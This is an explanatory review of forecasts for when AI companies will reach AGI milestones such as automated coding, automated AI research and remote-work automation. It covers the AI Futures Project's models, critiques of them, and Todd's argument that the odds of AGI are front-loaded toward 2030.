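# Forecasting when AI companies will reach AGI and automate remote work, and how far the dates depend on continued rapid progress

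## What is being forecast, and what progress has depended on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies are trying to build it, and AI researchers, economists and specialist forecasters estimate when the companies will succeed. Their dates range from 2027 to after 2100, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they use "AGI" to mean different events.

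Wording made a large difference to the forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI academics. The median answer was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable, as reported in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecasting group AI Futures Project's account of its own quantitative model. A machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to do every job, so most of the 69-year gap cannot be a finding about technology. Cotra (2026) warned in *Six milestones for AI automation* that definitions also matter for people who expect AGI within a few years, because changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

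### Four milestones

An Automated Coder (AC) is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project also requires the AI to match what the company's human coders could do without AI, while using no more than 5 percent of the company's compute (processing time on specialised chips).

Human engineers can still be useful once AC is reached. Cotra separates three levels of automation. AI is "adequate" in a field once it can make any headway with no people involved. Farming has not reached this level, because tractors produce nothing without farmers. AI reaches parity when removing it would slow the field more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would speed the field up, as in chess. AC is roughly parity for coding, and Cotra expects that at parity people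 will still be better than AI at many parts of the work.

Besides writing code, AI research involves choosing a direction, deciding which experiments should get the available chips, and interpreting the results, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has this skill, and a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Under Cotra's test, AI research is fully automated if the leading company dismisses its whole technical staff and its technical progress slows by less than 25 percent. This test compares AI alone with people and AI working together, whereas the SAR test compares it with people alone, so a company could pass one test and fail the other.

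Remote-work automation means AI that can do, at acceptable cost and quality, the jobs a person can do entirely through a computer, such as bookkeeping, customer support, contract drafting and most office administration. SAR requires none of these skills, so a system could run an AI laboratory's research and still be bad at adjusting insurance claims.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's working test is whether the system, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI chips. By that test, TED-AI and remote-work automation nearly coincide. But remote-work automation requires only competent work, since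 a firm that needs a bookkeeper does not need the best one in the world. It should therefore come somewhat earlier than TED-AI, or at the same time. Most definitions of AGI fall near these last two milestones.

Someone could consistently expect AC in 2028, SAR in 2029, remote-work automation in 2033 and TED-AI in 2035. Coding would be automated first because programs come with tests that show whether they work. Research taste would take a little longer. Other occupations would come later because AI companies lack the data and practice needed to automate them, and matching the top expert in every field would take longer still. This person could truthfully give any of the four years when asked when "AI will arrive".

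Real forecasts have the same structure. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the median date for AC in mid-2032, with a 60 percent chance that AI would go from there to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at virtually everything) within three years. In the group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call SAR likely during 2027 but give TED-AI only a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

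Forecasters disagree about how far apart the milestones are. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that TED-AI should follow soon after a SAR, because a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI. But as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, people with later dates usually reject that step. They expect delays from outside the laboratory, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI research, so evidence that AI research is speeding up does little to settle the disagreement.

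### Existing, released, in wide use, visible in the economy

Even with the milestone fixed, "when" can refer to at least four dates: when the capability first exists inside the company that built it, when the company releases it, when many people and firms rely on it, and when it shows up in productivity or employment figures.

The gap before release can be short. The AI Futures Project dates the deployment of Mythos Preview inside Anthropic to 24 February 2026 and the model's release to 7 April, six weeks later. The gap could also be long if a company or a government decides that a system is too dangerous or too valuable to share. Almost all forecasts of AC and SAR are for the internal date, which outsiders may learn only afterwards.

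Wide use is harder to predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two precedents. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing after factories began to adopt it, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is slightly uneven, since signing up for a chatbot is adoption and not yet an economic effect, but it does show that software can spread without slow physical installation. Chip supply can also limit use, whatever the demand from customers. Under the AI Futures Project's test, a TED-AI can exist while the world has too few chips to run it in most of the jobs it could do.

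The gap between what AI can do and its economic effect is already a practical problem for forecasters. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of realistic assignments from many occupations, took a great deal of expert labour to build. GPT-5.2 matched industry professionals on it shortly after the benchmark's release, yet AI's economic impact remained muted, as Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* pointed out. Slow adoption might explain this. Epoch AI's explanation is that the test leaves out part of what the jobs involve, which would mean that AI could not yet do all of the work. A muted impact is consistent with both explanations, but they imply quite different dates for remote-work automation.

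Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would delay the milestones without proving the forecast wrong.

### What has driven progress

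AI companies spend money from investors and customers on chips, electricity, data and researchers to build better models. They use the chips to serve customers, train new models and run research experiments. The amount of calculation used to train a model is its training compute, and the share of chips used for experiments is the company's experimental compute. Researchers learn better algorithms from the experiments, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same amount of calculation. Better models earn more revenue, which helps pay for the next round of spending.

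AI models also need data to learn from, which for years was mostly text written by people. Companies now also build training environments, which are practice tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, with an automatic check on the result. Data gets less attention in the forecasting models than chips do. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and Lifland suspects that modeling data properly would push the dates somewhat later.

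In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists four ways companies have used these inputs: pretraining (learning to predict vast amounts of text), reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with a reward for success), test-time compute (letting a model calculate for longer before it answers) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). All four have kept producing gains so far, but the rate may vary. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, suggested in December 2025 that progress had sped up since 2024 because companies were expanding reinforcement learning very fast, and that they could not keep this up once it accounted for most of their training compute.

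The inputs also depend on one another. Researchers make little progress if they have good ideas but no chips to test them on, or chips but no ideas. When the AI Futures Project added experimental compute to a model that had previously counted only labour, its forecast date for full automation of coding moved about a year later. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more experimental compute, because each of them can now make better use of it. That makes it hard to tell whether the higher productivity or the extra compute caused the faster progress.

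Forecasters combine the contributions of hardware and algorithms in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model this year and uses four times as much compute to train its successor next year. Suppose its researchers also find methods that need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. The new model then has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute, and should be about as capable as a model trained by the old methods with twelve times the compute.

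Estimating how much compute new methods save at a given level of ability requires a way to measure ability. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project now displays its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks. In its model, each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of ECI points. The group also doubts that one number for training compute still determines what a model can do, now that companies train models in so many different ways.

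### What a forecast is

A careful forecaster spreads 100 percent probability over all the possible dates, including very late ones and "never", instead of naming a single year. People usually summarise this probability distribution by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

A median date doesn't show how wide a forecast is. In December 2025, Lifland gave AC a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027, about eighteen months away, a 50 percent chance by mid-2032, and a 90 percent chance by 2085, which left a 10 percent chance of an even longer wait. Such lopsided distributions are normal for this subject. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. By the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland's median for AC had moved to mid-2030, and in November Lifland joined the colleagues who think that SAR, a harder milestone, will probably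 come in 2027.

Forecasters use four main methods, and most combine them. One is to extend a trend, such as revenue or the length of programming task that AI can complete. In late 2025 the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this extrapolation some weight but grants that every earlier technology boom levelled off. A second method is to estimate how much effective compute a milestone requires and when companies will have it. Cotra did this in 2020, using the human brain as a yardstick, and got a median of 2050. A third is to ask experts, who know the technology but have no track record at dating AGI. The fourth is to consult betting markets and forecasting websites, which respond quickly to news but need a checkable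 definition of AGI. Sarma and colleagues think this narrower target probably makes their dates earlier. Whatever the method, the final forecast also depends on judgement. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's model, got a 70 percent chance of AC by January 2030 from the model, thought that overconfident, and published 60 percent.

### If the inputs grow more slowly

All of these methods rely on the recent past, when all the inputs grew quickly together. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue, though several things could stop them, including a technical plateau, a compute shortage, tighter credit and regulation. Forecasters with early dates do not assume that growth will continue unchanged. For example, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected training compute and the number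 of human researchers to grow more slowly, and progress to slow with them, before accounting for AI doing the research.

A calculation using effective compute shows how much the dates could depend on continued rapid progress. The figures below are invented and assume a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute.

| Case | Training compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly gain | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to the milestone |
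|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 4× | 3× | 12× | 2.8 |
| Compute growth slows | 2× | 3× | 6× | 3.9 |
| Compute stops growing | none | 3× | 3× | 6.3 |
| Research slows as well | none | 1.5× | 1.5× | 17 |
| AI speeds up research | none | 12× | 12× | 2.8 |

A moderate slowdown in chips delays the milestone by about a year. The long delay occurs when algorithmic progress slows too, which is a real danger because researchers need compute for experiments to improve algorithms. In the bottom row, AI does so much of the research that the milestone arrives on the original date even with no growth in training compute. This would require algorithms to improve a little over twice as fast as in the first row (measured in doublings per year), or about six times as fast as in the row where research has slowed.

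When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, slower projected growth in compute and staff pushed its date for full coding automation back by about a year, and a lower estimate of how much AI helps with research before then pushed it back by about two years. So forecasters who agree on every definition can still differ by decades, depending on how long they expect the supply of money, chips and researchers to keep growing at the recent pace, and how much of any shortfall they expect AI to make up.

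## The view that AI research will be automated in 2027 or 2028

The forecasters with the earliest dates expect AI companies to automate their own research within about two years, and much broader automation to follow quickly. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed version of the case. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a SAR was likely in 2027, with a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. The main reason they gave was a report from METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models now improve.

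On this view, AI is close to automating coding, and its research judgement is improving too. AI with both skills can do most AI research, which would speed up AI progress and take AI from SAR to TED-AI.

### Coding and research judgement

People who hold this view think AI can already do very large programming jobs when a computer can check the result. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, supports them by comparing time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes with a stated probability, here 50 percent. On software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the horizon seems to be about 20 times as long as on METR's standard set of tasks, whereas Redwood had expected about four times. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies,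 though, the horizon is only a half or a third as long as on METR's set. These ratios mean that AI can handle easily checked jobs some 40 to 60 times as long as the everyday work it would have to take over to become an Automated Coder.

There is less evidence on research judgement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites preliminary, unpublished results from the evaluation group P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. Halstead took this as a reason to expect human-level coding sooner as well. But P-Zero Research used tasks with checkable answers, whereas a research director often has to choose between projects whose value nobody will know for months.

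OpenAI says its agents now finish 46 percent of the tasks its researchers give them that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers presumably choose tasks that suit an agent, so the share would probably be lower for all research tasks of that length.

### The software feedback loop

Better AI can do more AI research, which produces better AI. Forecasters call this the software feedback loop when the improvement comes from algorithms and training methods, because it could then continue without new chips.

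Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the research it can do on the same chips. Suppose also that each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. With twice the research capacity, the company finishes the next doubling in 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 of the time. Successive doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on, and progress keeps accelerating until the software approaches some limit. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much research as the last, doublings take 12, 15 and then about 19 months, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly.

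Progress accelerates only if each gain in AI's research ability more than offsets the extra difficulty of finding the next one. This is harder with a fixed supply of chips, because research also depends on experiments, which need chips to run. If the AI spends so much time waiting for results that doubling software efficiency yields only 1.4 times as much useful research, then even in the favourable case above, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last (1.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.07).

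The reasoning behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, includes an answer to this objection. Smarter researchers use compute more efficiently, and about half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. If automated researchers made algorithms improve ten times as fast while the stock of chips stayed the same, overall progress would be about five times as fast as before. This is a good reply to the claim that progress must stop when the chip supply stops growing, but it doesn't establish that researchers could improve algorithms ten times as fast without more chips to experiment on.

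The loop is weaker while people still do part of the research. Forecasters therefore distinguish uplift, the factor by which AI makes workers faster at their work, from AI-attributable acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. A programmer who works twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish, and faster programming doesn't increase the supply of chips. Lifland and colleagues stress the distinction because they infer from METR's report that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a much larger effect than making its employees 1.7 times as productive.

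People who hold this view expect the same loop to take AI from SAR to TED-AI. Tadepalli notes that people who forecast later dates usually dispute this step.

### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project's first forecast in this style was a story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

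The story drew on a statistical model that forecast when a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat stronger than AC, would arrive, partly by extending METR's trend in time horizons. In many of the model's simulations the trend was superexponential, with each doubling of the horizon taking 10 percent less time than the one before.

A physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal criticized this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the series 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … adds up to 50 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whatever it is today. titotal pointed out that the starting point therefore hardly affects the date. If AI's present horizon were a thousandth as long, it would need about ten extra doublings, which would take 50 months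 on an ordinary exponential with a five-month doubling time. On the superexponential curve, a milestone ten doublings away would slip only from 33 months to 44. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. titotal also objected that the model's allowance for AI already speeding up research fitted the past badly when extended backwards.

Lifland agreed with some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the curve. He argued that an AI that can do tasks of any length has an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI arrives on any finite date, the trend must grow faster than an exponential at some point before then. That is a fair argument for an eventual upward bend, but it doesn't justify choosing 10 percent or thinking that the bend has already begun.

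The model's date for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030, and in August 2026 Lifland wrote that the later date looked more accurate. By then the group had replaced the model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also checked the story against events. In February 2026 they estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, and by July they put it at about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the year the story describes would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029.

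### How the AI Futures Model works

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, simulates a leading AI company. It starts with effective compute, which grows as the company buys more chips and finds better algorithms. It then converts effective compute into points on the ECI. On the scale used, the best AI scored 161 in August 2026 and was gaining 15 points a year.

The model treats coding as a range of tasks that vary in difficulty. As AI gains points, it can do more of these tasks, and it reaches AC when it can do all of them without people. The model adds the work of people and AI agents to get total coding labour.

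More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, as far as its experimental compute allows. How much it learns from them depends on research taste, which in the model also improves as AI does. The three forecasters estimate that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a median researcher's, so AI could keep speeding up research for some time after catching up with the typical employee. The experiments produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute, and the calculation repeats with a more capable AI.

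Until August 2026, the simulated company benefited from a new algorithm immediately. The model now includes the training run needed before a discovery improves the company's AI, which made the period after AC somewhat longer. The model had lacked this delay for months, and Halstead suspects that it omits other steps of the same kind. Halstead therefore makes the period from AC to TED-AI last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. The model also omits the help AI might give in designing and making chips, which would shorten this period, so Halstead caps it at two, five or ten years in most of the simulations.

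### Where to put the threshold for automated coding

The date depends heavily on how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The forecasters at first set this level using time horizons alone, so they had to decide what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, at 80 percent reliability, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Kokotajlo also estimated that AI time horizons were doubling every four months. If that growth is a plain exponential, the lower requirement brings the Automated Coder about six months closer.

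By August the authors thought the method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They also acknowledged that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, and that the answer can change the forecast date enormously. titotal had said something similar about the earlier model. The authors kept time horizons as one method and added two others, based on revenue and coding uplift.

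The revenue method assumes that the leading AI company's annual revenue grows exponentially with its ECI score. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the score, or about tenfold a year. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and use a current rate of fivefold to sevenfold a year. They then guess how much revenue a company would have when it reached AC. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and the share of its chips that a company uses to serve customers.

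They give most weight to uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed, so the useful part is whatever exceeds 1. The method assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that engineers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that (uplift − 1) was doubling every five months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. For AC, (uplift − 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues got a date of May 2028. The other rows below apply the same formula to different inputs.

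| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 | early 2030 |

Current uplift is very uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, whereas a METR study measured 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its figure is too low, because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. This disagreement affects the forecast fairly little. Lowering the estimate from 4 to 1.2 divides (uplift − 1) by 15 but delays AC by only 20 months, because the method counts doublings of that quantity.

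The doubling time matters more, and it is estimated mainly from employees' reports about themselves. The uplift that Anthropic's staff reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, released during the period, was unusually good for its date. Employees probably exaggerate, but a steady exaggeration wouldn't distort the growth rate much. The rate would be overstated if they exaggerated more as the tools became more exciting. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly in deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both suspected slower growth.

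The full model takes today's uplift and doubling time as inputs, then works out the level of AC from how the simulated automation unfolds. It also lets the doubling time shorten as AC approaches. Time horizons, revenue and uplift all gave similar dates for Kokotajlo's inputs, which made him slightly more confident. Some of the agreement may reflect the choice of inputs. The authors tried not to look at results first, but they concede that they may have picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, and Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before settling on its inputs.

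Halstead also argued in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that poor judgement and misbehaviour may soon limit AI's usefulness to engineers more than any lack of technical skill. If companies can't fix those problems as quickly as they improve the skill, uplift will grow more slowly than expected from its trend.

### The November 2026 forecasts

METR's report came out less than three months later. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. By the measure of this speedup, the world was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The 2025 model was slower partly because it assumed less help from AI before full automation, and METR's estimate suggested that this assumption was wrong.

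Lifland and colleagues responded with several simple extrapolations and a modified run of the full model, this time looking mainly at SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate |
| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | The speed-up that employees report keeps growing exponentially |
| Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 | Research tasks keep moving to higher levels of automation at the recent rate |
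| Uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | Each further point multiplies uplift by more than the last one did |
| Davidson's toy model | some time in 2027 | Better software alone can keep progress accelerating |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | METR's estimate is right and so is the model's structure |

The research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model. It extends the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work. The date it gives depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The forecasters considered it important that a straight line still reaches SAR in 2027, because the result doesn't require a runaway loop. It does require the recent burst of progress to continue for most of another year.

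The labour-uplift method applies the August formula to research staff in general and gives the latest of the six dates. The authors think this date could be too early, because employees may overstate how much AI helps them, or too late, because a plain exponential may be too slow.

Anthropic has published a graph of the share of its research and development tasks at each of several levels of automation. Extending the graph's lines gives a SAR in late 2027. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the share at the highest level, which seems to mean full autonomy, is still zero. That level has no trend to extend, so the extrapolation has to rely on how tasks have moved through the lower levels. He also expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify, even if AI can do every task that someone can write down. In that case, a company could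 reach 100 percent at the highest level without having a SAR.

The method based on ECI points observes that a given gain in AI's general ability now adds more to uplift than it used to, and extends this increase in a straight line. This gives December 2027 if employees' reports of past uplift are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago. The assumption resembles the one titotal criticised, because it makes uplift grow faster than exponentially with each ECI point, and there is only a short history from which to estimate how quickly that growth accelerates.

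Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the software feedback loop, built a toy model that reaches superintelligence in around a year if a "software-only singularity" happens, meaning that the loop accelerates without extra chips. SAR would have to come before that, so during 2027. The calculation covers only how fast the loop would run and leaves open whether it will run at all.

For the February date, the authors ran their existing model many times and kept only the simulations in which AI's contribution matched METR's estimate. In the typical remaining simulation, AI had already matched a median researcher's taste by September 2026. When they also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later because growth was slower in the simulations that remained.

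Filtering makes sense if the model has the right structure and only its settings were wrong. But so few simulations had reached an acceleration of 1.7 that the February date depends on unusual settings, and the authors don't yet know why their model failed. They tried changing its inputs and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion and called the analysis highly preliminary. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

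The six dates are also less independent than they look. Two of the methods use the same model, in simplified or complete form, the labour-uplift method and one version of the ECI method both use employees' own reports, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress in 2026 was unusually fast for some temporary reason, most of the dates would move later. Anthropic also had METR withhold most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check whether there was such a reason.

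### Christiano, OpenAI and others

Paul Christiano reached a similar view without using the AI Futures Model. He heads the Alignment Research Center, previously led alignment research at OpenAI, and recently joined its board, though his forecasts are personal. In *Paul Christiano*, a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He uses the term for AI so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. This is a higher bar than TED-AI, so his forecast for November 2027 is not obviously more cautious than the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI by the end of that year.

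Christiano gives the same feedback loop as his reason. He expects automating AI development to increase both the quality and the quantity of the labour that goes into it, according to remarks reproduced in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cotra likewise calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this the naive extrapolation. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its report.

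In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met one of its targets, which was to have an automated "research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46 percent of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks. Unless the announcement and the 46 percent figure cover quite different kinds of work, the intern can do some tasks that last for days but isn't reliable at tasks that last for hours.

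OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company describes a system that advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. This is weaker than a SAR, which a company would rather rely on than the best human team, so OpenAI could hit its target on time without confirming the AI Futures Project's forecast. OpenAI also expects overall progress to increase less than the amount of code its researchers write and the number of experiments they run, because research has many other bottlenecks. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or impress investors. But OpenAI knows more about its unreleased systems than outsiders do.

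Some people accept most of the reasoning but expect slightly later dates. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, is more doubtful than Kokotajlo that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent and Erdil puts it at around 20 percent.

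## The view that AGI comes around 2030 or progress slows

Like Erdil, many forecasters see a serious chance both of AGI within a few years and of a long wait. A common reason is that companies can't keep increasing compute and research staff at the current pace much past 2030. Either they reach AGI while both are still growing fast, or AI improves more slowly afterwards.

Todd made the fullest case for this view in March 2025, in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and updated it in October 2026. He defines AGI as AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, which is close to TED-AI. He puts the chance of reaching it by 2035 above 50 percent, and expects that we will know between 2028 and 2032 whether it is coming soon.

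### The four drivers

Todd's case starts from four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding. In pretraining, effective compute has grown about twelvefold a year. At that rate, by around 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. That increase would be about as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, to GPT-4. Pretraining has recently grown somewhat more slowly, which Todd attributes to companies finding better uses for their chips.

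One of those uses is reinforcement learning on a model's written reasoning, with problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, which had this extra training, scored 70 percent in 2024, about the same as the experts. Correct solutions can also be used to train the next model, which eases the shortage of human-written text. But reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 to most of it now, and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow at that point.

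A model can also use more compute while it answers. o1 solved steadily more coding problems when OpenAI let it think for up to 100 times longer. Todd estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for the equivalent of about a minute and o1 for about an hour, while the AI system that solved a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) in 2026 used the equivalent of about a thousand years. Customers can therefore buy some abilities early, and Todd estimates that paying 100,000 times as much could get them an answer that would otherwise be two years away.

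A model running in agent scaffolding has to get many steps right in a row, so small gains in reliability matter a great deal. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes a 20-step task only 12 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it 82 percent of the time. This helps explain why agents disappointed many people in 2025 and then became very useful to programmers within a few months.

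Todd expects at least one new driver of AI progress by 2030, since researchers have found one every year or two. He expects this to continue only as long as companies keep adding chips and talent, so a fifth driver offers little protection against a slowdown in both.

### The argument and its critics

Todd's reasoning from these drivers to a date has four premises, and different critics reject different ones.

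1. Compute and research staff will keep growing fast until at least 2028. Companies are already building the data centres. Someone who expects a financial crisis, a war over Taiwan (where one company makes all the leading AI chips) or severe regulation before then would disagree.
2. That much growth could be enough to reach AGI. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, rejects this. Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks AI will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".
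3. Compute and staff can't keep growing this fast much past 2030. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and OpenAI, which went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, can't repeat that many times before talent runs short. A critic could answer that trillions of dollars in AI revenue would pay for much faster construction, and Todd accepts that it might.
4. When compute and staff grow more slowly, AI will improve more slowly too, unless AI does enough of the research itself. Todd estimates that two years' worth of recent progress could then take five to seven. The AI Futures Project expects that exception to apply.

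Nobody knows how much more compute and research AGI needs. The faster companies add both, the more likely they are to reach the required amount in any given year. So the yearly chance of AGI should be unusually high until about 2030, and lower in later years if AGI has not arrived.

Some sceptics dispute only the exception for AI doing its own research. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI can help improve itself but denies that this leads to a fast takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is also sceptical of self-improving AI. If they are right, Todd's argument still holds, but a slowdown around 2030 becomes more likely.

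### Early AGI or a long wait

People who accept all four premises can still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they can disagree about how much effective compute it requires. If it requires 100 times today's level, twelvefold yearly growth would get there in under two years. If it requires a billion times today's level, four years of twelvefold growth would still leave effective compute nearly 50,000-fold short, and doubling every year from then on would take almost 16 more years.

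Todd gives about a 40 percent chance to AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30 percent to progress slowing from about 2029 but AI still having those effects before 2036, and 30 percent to everything else, mainly a long wait. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next. Under his numbers, the yearly chance of transformative AI falls less than his argument suggests. If the fast scenario runs through 2029, the chance is about 15 percent a year until then and 11 percent a year from 2030 to 2035, given that transformative AI has not already arrived. If the fast scenario runs through 2030 instead, the yearly chance does not fall.

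People who hold this view watch input growth as closely as AI's abilities because the length of the fast period matters so much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) follows two indicators that reflect both. The first is revenue, since customers pay for AI that is useful to them and their money funds the next round of chips. The second is the price of renting a chip, which should rise as the work an AI can do on it becomes more valuable. Rental prices had been falling by about 30 percent a year, then rose 30 percent in four months. The rise may reflect more capable AI, but a chip shortage would also raise prices.

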